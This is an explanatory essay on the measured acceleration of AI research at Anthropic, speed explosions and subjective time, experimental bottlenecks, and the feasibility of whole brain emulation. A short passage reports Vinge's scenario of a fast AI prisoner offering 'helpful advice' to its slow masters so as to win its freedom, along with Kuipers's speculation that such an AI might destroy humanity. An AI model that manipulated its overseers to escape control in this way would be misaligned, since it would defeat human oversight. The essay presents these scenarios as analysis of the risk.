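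Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR measured improvement with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

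METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't causing the current acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the old one and 80% of the increase comes from AI, its pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one.

Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new type of model can speed up progress even if researchers developed it without using AI.

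Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping its competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up, so the 80% figure is much harder to check than the 1.9 figure.

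Redaction and careful wording can affect what the public learns. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it said a factor above 2 was plausible, and the evaluator METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

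Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out the reading that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He accepts that someone who looked only at released models could reach that conclusion.

### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

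A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the algorithms use that power. Computing power is growing no faster than before, so the whole increase in pace has to come from better algorithms. Suppose each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double progress from two units a year to four while computing power still supplies one, algorithms must supply three, which means improving three times as fast. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the earlier progress, they would have to improve two and a half times as fast.

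Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. If algorithms supplied nine-tenths of that growth, they would need to improve only about 2.1 times as fast to double the overall pace.

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes, for simplicity, that labour and computing for experiments matter equally. With a fixed supply of computing, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that pace takes nine times the labour, and multiplying it by 2.1 takes about four and a half times. Cotra's own range is four to nine times the labour.

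The easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic can't hire people much faster than before, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about ten, which means each researcher would do ten days' work in a day. She notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain some Anthropic staff report informally. Such reports are unreliable, so the match is only weak support for her estimate, which also depends on the assumed equation.

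### Where the work piles up

Researchers disagree about whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, extra labour could largely replace computing power. In another, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on leading models, labour and computing power had to grow together. If the second version is right, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computers. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

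People can be a bottleneck too. Anthropic's engineers now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it, and its staff have far more new ideas than they can pursue. More AI may ease some of this. Anthropic tested an automated reviewer on its past code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website, leaving people to find the rest.

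Other fields show the same pattern. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. As in Luuk's simulation, better thinking had not made the tests any faster. About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

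Such bottlenecks may be weaker in AI research because much of it is digital, but they help explain why eight times as much code brought only about twice the progress at Anthropic. METR's estimate already includes the effect of any bottlenecks that existed during that year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

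### A faster pace or a rising one

METR's assessment is good evidence that the software loop exists. People are still part of that loop, since METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

The doubled pace doesn't show that each round of improvement speeds up the next. If the pace doubled in October 2025 and then held steady, the following year would bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate, and so would every year after it. If the pace instead climbed steadily over that year to three times its old level, the year would also bring two years' worth of progress, but the next would bring four if the climb continued. METR's average for a single year is consistent with both scenarios. Even the steady climb would never produce a finite-time singularity.

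Cotra thinks researchers will probably keep getting faster as AI improves, and calculates that a simple extrapolation would reach superintelligence within a year. This is possible, but only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems. If both grow at the same rate, progress will stay at twice the old pace. Forethought's rough odds for the software loop, between 50% and 60%, fairly reflect how little anyone knows about which will grow faster.

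In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish three measures, one of which is the share of research that AI does. That share can't show whether AI progress is speeding up, because Claude's share of the code could rise from 80% to 95% while the models improved no faster than before. Outsiders would need to see the pace of progress over several successive generations of models, measured the same way each time. This is getting harder because the best models now score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index.

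One measure without that problem is pretraining loss, which records how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI has published its figures going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and Kaplan has published Anthropic's. But the measure leaves out everything models learn in the second stage, when they are trained by reinforcement learning in skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

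## Fast progress and the idea that time stops

METR found that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as much per calendar year as before. The company's engineers don't think any faster than they did in 2024. Writers on the singularity often conflate this kind of fast progress with the ideas that minds will run faster than human brains and that time itself will stop.

The rate of progress, the speed of thought and the rate at which time passes are different things. If a drug company hires ten times as many chemists, it will probably discover more drugs each year, though no chemist thinks any faster. If it instead hires one chemist who thinks a thousand times as fast, it may discover hardly any more, because each reaction still takes a week. Time passes at the same rate in both cases.

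*Subjective time* is time measured by the steps a mind takes. If the computer running a mind doubles in speed, two subjective hours pass for every hour of clock time. A *speed explosion* is a rapid rise in how fast minds or computers run. In Chalmers's view, it could in principle happen without an intelligence explosion, and vice versa.

### What outsiders would see

Hutter asks who would notice a speed explosion. He imagines a society of intelligent programs, perhaps uploaded people, living in a virtual world on computers that keep getting faster. He calls these programs insiders and the ordinary people who watch them outsiders.

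What outsiders see depends on how the computing power grows. In an *inward* explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever more efficient computer. The insiders supply the blueprints and robots in real factories build the machines, with less and less human involvement. Soon the insiders' activities are too fast for outsiders to follow. Outsiders could record them and play them back in slow motion, but if the insiders lived a thousand times faster, one day's recording would take 2.7 years to watch. Eventually the recording equipment would be too slow as well, and outsiders could measure only coarse statistical properties of the whole system.

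The insiders could slow down to talk, but a human brain can take in only a limited amount of information per hour. Brain implants would help for a while. Hutter expects the artificial part of a person with implants to grow until the biological part no longer matters and the person is in effect an insider.

He also argues from information theory that an efficient society has good reasons to compress its data, and that perfectly compressed data looks exactly like random noise. He therefore doubts that outsiders would still connect what they saw with intelligence. This seems too strong. If a sealed computer kept sending out working designs for better computers, people would guess that something intelligent was inside, even if the rest of its output looked like noise. Chalmers likewise thinks that even an inward explosion would probably have effects outside, though he agrees that outsiders are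 unlikely to observe the whole process.

In an *outward* explosion, more and more matter becomes computers of the same efficiency. Outsiders would easily notice this because they would be competing with the computers for resources. Hutter thinks outsiders could probably only flee, and not for long, since in theory only the speed of light limits how fast the computers could spread. Computing today is growing in both ways, with more computers as well as faster ones.

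### What insiders would notice

In the simplest case, all the extra computing power goes into running the whole virtual world faster, including its inhabitants, weather and clocks. The inhabitants wouldn't notice, because everything around them would speed up as much as they did. Breakfast, for example, would still take twenty virtual minutes.

They could detect the change only through a window onto the real world, where everything would seem to slow down. Hutter adds that the people outside would look slower but no less intelligent.

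The insiders might instead use the extra power to support a larger population. Nobody would then run faster, but a bigger society might produce more inventions per calendar year. Hutter considers whether such a society could become superintelligent as a whole, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. He isn't convinced, because it isn't obvious that collective intelligence keeps increasing in very large groups, and involving more people in a decision doesn't clearly improve it.

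So the insiders might feel nothing unusual while the outsiders see only a blur. Hutter asks in what sense an intelligence explosion would then have happened, and compares it to a tree falling in a forest with nobody around to hear it.

Chalmers is more inclined to think that somebody would notice. The insiders could recognise changes in how they think, as opposed to how fast, and their world would probably contain some processes that hadn't sped up, which they could use for comparison. Chip manufacturing is an obvious example. If a batch of new chips takes three months to make, minds running a thousand times faster would wait 250 subjective years for it, which they could hardly fail to notice.

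### When the outside world would seem to stop

Whether the world outside the window merely slows down or seems to stop depends on how the insiders' speed grows. Let s(t) be the number of subjective years that a mind lives per calendar year at date t. A mind at human speed has s = 1. The subjective time it lives between two dates is the area under the curve of s:

subjective time = ∫ s(t) dt

For a mind running at a fixed 1,000 times human speed, one day outside lasts 1,000 subjective days, or about 2.7 years. Someone outside who takes half a second to say "hello" seems to take more than eight minutes. The outside world seems extremely slow, but it doesn't get any slower because the mind's speed is fixed.

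If the speed starts at 1,000 and doubles every calendar year, it passes a million after ten years, and the same "hello" takes almost six subjective days. By then the mind has lived about 1.5 million subjective years, and after another ten calendar years, about 1.5 billion. The total is finite at every date, however long the exponential growth continues.

To get an infinite total by a fixed date T, the speed has to grow like a hyperbola:

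s(t) = 1/(T − t)

If T is one year away and we measure time in years, the mind starts at human speed. The subjective time it has lived so far is the natural logarithm of its current speed.

| Calendar time left before T | Speed | Subjective years lived so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0 |
| 6 months | 2 | 0.7 |
| 1 month | 12 | 2.5 |
| 1 day | 365 | 5.9 |
| 1 hour | about 8,800 | 9.1 |
| 1 second | about 32 million | 17.3 |

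Each time the remaining calendar time halves, the speed doubles and the mind lives about eight more months of subjective time. The remaining time can halve any number of times before T, so the total subjective time grows without limit. Hutter is describing this case when he writes that the external universe would "get slower and slower and ultimately come to a halt".

But the total grows surprisingly slowly. With one second to go, the mind has lived only 17 years. If it had started at a thousand times human speed and accelerated in the same proportion, it would have lived about 17,000 years. The same logarithm appears in Moravec's 1999 model, in which knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computer speed. In that model, speed follows the hyperbola and knowledge follows its logarithm, so both become infinite on the same date, but knowledge lags far behind until then.

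A mind can become infinitely fast at a fixed date T and still live through only a finite amount of subjective time. With a speed of 1/√(T − t), it lives only two subjective years during the final year before T. For the total to be infinite, the speed has to rise about as steeply as 1/(T − t), or more steeply.

In Solomonoff's scenario, each doubling of computer speed takes half as many calendar years as the one before. But AI researchers who speed up with their computers experience every doubling as taking two years, the same pace human engineers used to keep, so their progress per subjective year stays constant.

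T arrives on an outsider's clock like any other moment, but the insider never reaches it, because T is still in the future at every moment of the insider's life. The insider sees the outside world move more and more slowly but never sees it stop, so "time stops" describes the limit that the insider's view approaches.

Even that requires unlimited speed, which both Hutter and Chalmers expect the laws of physics to rule out. With an upper limit, the subjective time before T is finite. If the mind in the table can't exceed a million times human speed, it reaches that limit about 32 seconds before T, after 13.8 subjective years. It experiences those last 32 seconds as one more year. After T, the outside world carries on, but to the mind it seems to run at a millionth of its normal pace.

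### A black hole with the roles reversed

Vinge used a black hole as an image of something people can't see into, but Hutter uses one to compare clocks. An astronaut who falls into a black hole crosses the horizon and hits the singularity after a finite time by their own watch. Someone watching from far away sees the astronaut move more and more slowly and never sees the crossing.

In a speed explosion, an outsider reaches date T within the year, while an insider looking out sees the outsider slow down and never quite arrive. The outsider, left behind in the ordinary world, therefore corresponds to the falling astronaut, and the insider, whose mind is accelerated, corresponds to the distant observer. This is why Hutter calls the effect the inverse of flying into a black hole.

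The comparison applies only to how long each party waits. Near a black hole, gravity affects clocks themselves. The Physics FAQ, an online collection of answers to common questions, describes a traveller who hovers just outside the horizon and then returns, having aged less than the people who stayed home.

Nothing like this happens to the insiders. Physical time doesn't slow down or stop for them or anyone else. A clock on the casing of their computer keeps the same time as a clock across the street, and only the calculations inside the computer run faster.

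### Faster thinking and greater intelligence

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises one of Walsh's arguments against the singularity: a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, no matter how fast it thinks. Vinge had used a fast dog in 1993 to make the same distinction between speed and intelligence.

In *Genius dogs*, a message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1997) asked whether a human brain would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough. He pointed out that any person of normal intelligence with enough scrap paper could work as a universal Turing machine, a device that can carry out any computer program. A fast enough person could therefore, in principle, carry out a superintelligent program by hand. But somebody would have to write the program first, and the person following it might understand it no better than the man in Searle's Chinese room understands Chinese.

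Hutter separates the effects of speed by imagining an agent interacting with an environment. If both speed up equally and no outside clock is available, nothing changes.

If only the environment speeds up, the agent is like an office worker whose slow colleagues start replying immediately. It gets more information before each decision and decides better, as long as it has the computing power to process that information. Beyond some point, more information doesn't help because the agent can't search through it all.

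If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about everything it observes and so make better-reasoned decisions, but it observes less per hour of its own time. Hutter suspects that this improvement also has a limit, because a limited amount of information supports only a limited number of conclusions.

Extra speed can still look much like extra intelligence. A chess program that searches for longer finds better moves, and many other search and planning programs improve with more computing power. Hutter notes that on complicated learning problems they usually stop improving before they reach the best possible result.

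*Think Twice* (2013), an essay defending the singularity, gives a reason to expect larger benefits. Neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second, so a brain that has to react within a second can take only about a hundred steps in sequence. A computer can take billions in that time. A fast mind could therefore use long chains of calculation that no brain could finish in time, though it would still need to know which calculations were worth doing.

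Chalmers grants that the boundary is blurred. He proposes distinguishing improvements in speed from improvements in algorithms, then stipulating which count as improvements in "intelligence". That seems sensible, because it lets people argue about what a faster mind could do instead of what to call it.

The intelligence and speed explosions could also happen together. In Chalmers's example, each machine takes two subjective years to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. On these assumptions, both speed and intelligence become infinite after four calendar years, but speed grows much faster. About a day and a half before that point, the machines are 1,024 times as fast as at the start but only 2.6 times as intelligent.

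### A weekend of 8,200 years

In *What about the Singularity?*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2006) imagines that his laboratory builds a human-level AI around noon on a Friday. Everybody leaves to celebrate without shutting down the computers and comes back at noon on Monday, 72 hours later. If the AI thinks a million times as fast as a human, it has had more than 8,200 subjective years to decide what to do next.

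Kuipers doesn't worry much about a mind that runs far faster than ours, because he thinks it would more than likely go insane from boredom. Vinge guessed that a mind with nothing but extra speed would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, three weeks outside is about 57,000 years for that mind. But boredom may be a problem only for minds built like ours, and a program that gets bored could pause itself.

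If the AI stays sane, finds ways to educate itself and creates others like itself for company, Kuipers expects it to be somewhere unimaginable to us by the end of the weekend. It might destroy humanity, either deliberately or by accident while learning something else, or it might leave.

The example is also an extreme case of an agent that speeds up while its environment doesn't. For the AI, a search engine that replies in a tenth of a second would take more than a day, and an expert who answers an email in an hour would take 114 years. Over a weekend, the AI would have as much time to think as a whole civilisation, but would get only a weekend's worth of news. This might be enough to transform mathematics, where it could check its own results, but would be much less useful in medicine.

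Speed alone could still make such an AI hard to control. Vinge imagines a prisoner locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argues that the prisoner, over years of their own time, could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. The prisoner needn't be more intelligent than the masters. A few years for the prisoner would be only a minute or two for the masters, who would hardly have time to notice anything wrong.

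### Experiments that take their own time

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objected in 2008 that thinking is only part of science, "maybe even a small part". In *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, he imagines that people recognise the first smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says that "not much" happens the next day.

Kelly calls the opposite view "thinkism", the belief that a sufficiently intelligent mind can solve problems just by thinking about them. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading and thinking about all the existing papers, because the papers don't contain enough data. New data come from experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because thinking faster doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times as intelligent as today's would still learn nothing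 new about subatomic particles without a collider.

This is the kind of bottleneck that Thorstad described, and its effect on the pace of a whole project is easy to calculate. If waiting for experiments takes up a fraction w of the original time, and thinking becomes s times as fast, the project goes faster by a factor of:

1/(w + (1 − w)/s)

Suppose a ten-year project consists of five years of thinking and five years of waiting. If the researchers think a thousand times as fast, the thinking takes less than two days, but the project still takes about five years, so its pace only about doubles. For a project to go a hundred times as fast, waiting could make up no more than 1% of it. To the accelerated researchers, the five years of waiting would feel like 5,000 years.

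The Technium essay argues against an *instant* singularity. Kelly accepts that a superintelligent AI would speed up science, he hopes significantly, and would ask questions no human would ask. His argument doesn't rule out a twofold or even tenfold acceleration, either of which could change the world within a generation.

### How to shorten the wait

The calculation treats the five years of waiting as fixed. *Think Twice*, a direct reply to Kelly, disputes this and lists four ways to speed up experimental work: do each experiment faster, get more information out of it, do many at once, and choose better ones.

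Parallel experiments are already routine in drug research. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at a time and uses only 23 nanolitres of each. Smaller experiments can also be quicker. A physicist could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, and could repeat the drop thousands of times in the time it takes to climb the tower. With better sensors, an experiment that now needs a million cells might need only ten.

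How much this helps depends on whether each experiment needs the result of the one before. If the five years of waiting consist of 20 three-month experiments, and the researchers can run them in four batches of five, the waiting falls to one year. The whole project then takes just over a year, almost ten times as fast as before. If each experiment has to build on the last, the waiting stays at five years, however many laboratories are available. But a more intelligent scientist might need fewer rounds. *Think Twice* suggests such a mind might learn from ten experiments what we would learn from a thousand.

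As evidence that thinking can be the bottleneck, the essay cites the hot-air balloon. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make one, yet nobody is known to have flown in one until 1783. This is a good example of an invention that required a new idea rather than more data. But it doesn't show how many such inventions are left, and Kelly's own examples, ageing and nuclear fusion, don't look like cases of this kind.

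The essay also estimates that innovation went three or four times as fast during the Second World War as before it, although experiments took as long as ever. It calls this figure subjective, and some of the inventions it credits to the war, such as radar and the jet engine, already existed when the war began. Even if the estimate is accurate, a fourfold gain is closer to Kelly's expectations than to a thousandfold one.

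Simulation could remove some of the waiting. Kelly anticipates this argument and objects that scientists would have to test any model of a cell against real cells, at the speed of real cells. *Think Twice* concedes this but points out that they needn't repeat the test every time they use the model. Engineers don't build a trial bridge before each new one, because they can calculate from laws others have already confirmed. Fast minds could likewise check part of a model once and then use it at their own speed.

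Simulation therefore works best where people already know the rules. Hutter similarly argues that his insiders could invent new technologies, fashions and art inside their virtual world as fast as their computers allowed, but would find it hard or impossible to discover new physics there. For that they would need equipment in the real world and would have to wait for its results at the real world's pace.

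## Brain emulation as a way to strong AI without self-improvement

A computer model that reproduced a working human brain in enough detail would be strong AI as soon as it ran. A model of an accountant's brain could do accounts, and it could learn a new trade about as well as the accountant could. Building it would not require a machine that had first improved itself or a theory of how intelligence works.

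*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) explains why emulating a brain doesn't require a theory of how the whole brain works. Researchers would need a database of the brain's parts and connections, and the local rules by which each part changes. They could obtain both without knowing why any region is organised as it is. Similarly, a clerk could copy a novel letter by letter without knowing its language, and people who know the language could read the copy.

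Neuroscientists don't yet know which details of a brain an emulation must copy and which it can leave out. Most of the technical disagreement about uploading is about this question.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it only matches the brain's outputs, and an emulation if it produces them through the same internal causes. The report's example of a simulation is a large language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either remember the event or report that it couldn't.

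An emulation couldn't match its original exactly. A system of only three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny errors at the start would eventually make the copy behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom don't think this matters, because real brains are noisy too. If the model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, the emulation might order tea when the original would have ordered coffee, but the original could easily have ordered tea too.

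### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers uses brain emulation to argue that there will be strong AI. His argument has three premises:

- The human brain is a machine.
- People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
- If they emulate it, there will be AI of at least human level.

He uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, as the parts of every other organ seem to. "Before long" means within centuries. He supports the second premise by arguing that people can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as they like, and so can emulate any machine by simulating its physics. The third premise is nearly true by definition, since he measures intelligence by behaviour and an emulation behaves roughly as the person would.

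Some critics deny that a computer could do what a brain does. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the brain doesn't follow symbolic rules. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build an artificial system that uses the same quantum or non-symbolic processes, since strong AI needn't be an ordinary computer. His argument would face a bigger problem if a non-physical mind steered the brain. He sees little evidence for this but doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

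The second premise is the most open to doubt. Even if simulating all the physics of a brain is possible in principle, it may never be practical. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly point out that a computer may be able to compute whatever the brain computes without the computation being feasible. Feasibility depends on how much of the physics an emulation can leave out.

### Preserving and scanning a brain

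The usual plan starts with a dead brain. Technicians preserve its structure with chemicals, stain it with heavy metals and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. They then photograph every slice with an electron microscope. This produces an enormous stack of images, sharp enough to show individual synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other.

If the brain starts to decay before the preserving chemicals reach it, some detail is permanently lost. Losing a slice breaks every thin fibre that ran through it. Chemical preservation also ends the brain's electrical activity, so an emulated person might not remember the last minutes before death. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry, which partly determines how a synapse or neuron behaves.

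Two newer methods might help. In expansion microscopy, researchers swell the tissue until a light microscope can resolve its synapses, and they can label particular proteins at the same time. X-ray microscopes can image much thicker slices, so researchers have fewer slices to cut and realign.

Researchers have preserved a whole pig's brain well enough to keep its synapses visible, but nobody has scanned a whole mammalian brain in that detail. Even storing the images would be difficult. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a mouse brain would take up about an exabyte, or a million terabytes, and those of a human brain 2,000 to 2,800 times as much. The best compression methods shrink such data up to 128-fold, which would still leave at least about 16 exabytes for one person.

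One great advantage of scanning is that it can be done slowly, because the tissue is dead. Even if imaging a human brain took twenty years, the last slice would be in as good condition as the first.

### From images to a wiring map

The next step turns the images into a *connectome*, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Software aligns the slices, traces each neuron through them and marks its synapses. People then check the map for mistakes. The software sometimes joins two neurons into one, or loses track of a branch, which may leave half of a neuron's connections off the map.

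The largest complete connectome belongs to a male fruit fly. Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, published it in September 2026 with Google and several British groups. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett et al., 2026) counts 166,691 neurons in the fly's brain and nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord. AI helped people sort the neurons into 11,691 types (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*).

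Mapping the male fly's central nervous system took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even with AI doing most of the tracing, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. That is about 3,800 neurons per year of labour. At that rate, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take about 23 million years of labour.

The rate is improving, however. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of the first connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, at about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and the cost of recent maps of young zebrafish at about $100 per neuron. At the zebrafish price, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are bigger and harder to trace than a young fish's. The newest software makes at least ten times fewer errors of some important kinds, but mapping a human brain would need software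 whose output people hardly ever have to correct.

The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have densely traced is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human piece is about the same size, but researchers have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its neurons.

### What the map leaves out

*Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that a fly's connectome can be written as a table of numbers. The entry A_ij gives the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if j inhibits i. The table doesn't include the exact strength of each synapse, the delay before its signal arrives, or the electrical properties of each neuron. Two neurons with identical connections might need very different amounts of input before they fire.

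The most direct way to find these values is to record neurons in a living animal. Researchers can make neurons glow when they are active and film thousands of them at once, or insert electrodes that pick up individual signals from fewer neurons. They can also switch particular neurons on or off with light and see which others respond. This last method is especially useful because it helps show whether one neuron affects another, while two neurons that are merely active together may both be responding to a third.

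Recording lags well behind mapping, as the figures from Zanichelli and colleagues and the new fly map show.

| Animal | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at one time |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Whole nervous system, about ten times | About half the neurons |
| Fruit fly | Whole brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Young zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, with checking under way | About 80% of the brain |
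| Mouse | 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons, or 1% of the brain |
| Human | Less than a millionth of the brain | Tiny areas, in hospital patients |

Most of these recordings are also too slow to catch every signal, and they last only minutes or hours. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will record every neuron in a mammal's brain in the foreseeable future. They suggest recording every neuron in worms, fish and flies, learning there how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, and using that to fill in the missing values for mammals. No one knows yet whether predictions learned from fish would hold for humans.

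A connectome is also only a snapshot of a changing brain. It might show roughly how strong a synapse was at the moment of death, but it doesn't contain the rules by which use would have strengthened or weakened it. An emulated person with fixed synapses might remember her school but forget a new colleague as soon as he left the room. She couldn't learn a job, so she wouldn't be strong AI.

The chemical state of the brain is missing as well. A hungry fly and a well-fed fly can have the same wiring but react differently to sugar. Hundreds of hormones and other signalling chemicals adjust how whole groups of neurons respond, and researchers can track only a few of them in a working brain.

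Some of these gaps matter more for uploading than for strong AI. An emulation that kept the human brain's general organisation and ability to learn, but lost all the memories of the person it came from, would fail as an upload. It might still become strong AI if somebody brought it up and educated it, as Turing proposed for his child machine.

### Kenneth Miller's doubts and the worm

Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, raised many of these problems in a 2015 essay for the *New York Times*. In a passage that appears in Hot Air's *Will you ever be able to upload your brain?* (2015), he writes that neurons' output fibres vary in speed and reliability, that the branches that receive signals vary with their shape and molecules, and that all these parts keep adapting as the brain learns. He thought an emulation might therefore need the molecular details of every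 synapse and branch, and that it would be a very long time before anyone could preserve a brain well enough to supply them.

The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think*, a reply to Miller's essay, stresses that he accepts emulation in principle. He disagreed with people like Kurzweil about how long it would take. According to BioEdge's *Mind the gap*, he thought uploading could take centuries.

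One of his reasons was that mapping had barely begun. The best map he could cite in 2015 covered a speck of tissue with about 1,700 synapses, according to Electronic Design's *Neuroscientist considers problem of uploading the human brain*. The mouse map has about 300,000 times as many, although software found them and people have checked only a small share of the neurons. His point about scale is much weaker ten years later, at least for small mammals.

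Miller's point about molecular detail still stands. The Brain Preservation Foundation replied that nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs, so it might not need molecular detail. That is true, but Miller could still be right.

The roundworm is the best test of brain emulation so far. Biologists have had a map of the wiring between its 302 neurons since 1986. Fight Aging!'s *Neuroscientists Are Also Capable of Incoherent Arguments Against Cryonics* quotes a neuroscientist who studies the worm and argues that the map lacks most of what a simulation would need. A synapse contains thousands of proteins, and its presence shows only that one neuron might affect another, not how. In *Ken Hayworth’s personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, Hayworth answers that the failure to simulate the worm so far doesn't make the task impossible, and he attributes that failure to gaps in what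 biologists know about the animal.

Both positions imply that wiring alone wasn't enough to emulate the worm, but they differ on how hard it will be to find what else is needed. Models of the worm with a simulated body now reproduce some of its behaviours, which modestly supports Hayworth. But if emulating 302 neurons still takes this much work after forty years, Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity leaves very little time to emulate the 86 billion in a human brain.

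### Running the model

Once researchers have a wiring map and a value for every missing property, a computer has to update the whole brain many times a second. The simplest useful model of a neuron is like a leaky bucket. Signals from other neurons fill it, the contents slowly drain away, and if the level reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the bucket empties. For neuron i, with voltage V_i, the rule is roughly:

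τ dV_i/dt = −(V_i − V₀) + w Σ_j A_ij s_j

V₀ is the resting voltage, and τ sets how slowly the voltage leaks back to it. The last term adds up the input from all the other neurons, where s_j is the recent firing of neuron j and A_ij comes from the connectome. The constant w converts the number of synapses into a connection strength.

In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues ran a model of this kind for the brain of a female fly. As Mineault describes it, they gave every neuron the same properties and used a single w, found by trial and error, for all connections. Twenty synapses therefore had exactly twice the effect of ten, regardless of any differences between them. This is obviously wrong in detail, but the model got some simple circuits right. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that control feeding.

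That result is evidence against the view that an emulation always needs molecular detail. It is weaker evidence about human brains, because fly brains are very similar to one another and their wiring determines much of what flies do. Mineault notes that learning plays a far larger role in the human cortex.

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to emulate a human brain in real time at each level of detail, and when a million dollars would buy that much.

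| Level of detail | What the model follows | Operations per second | Year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 |
| Spiking network | When each neuron fires | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | Electrical currents within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 |
| Proteome | Amounts of proteins as well | 10²⁶ | 2048 |
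| States of protein complexes | How groups of proteins change their state | 10²⁷ | 2052 |
| Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell they are | 10³⁰ | 2063 |
| Single molecules | Random behaviour of each molecule | 10⁴³ | 2111 |

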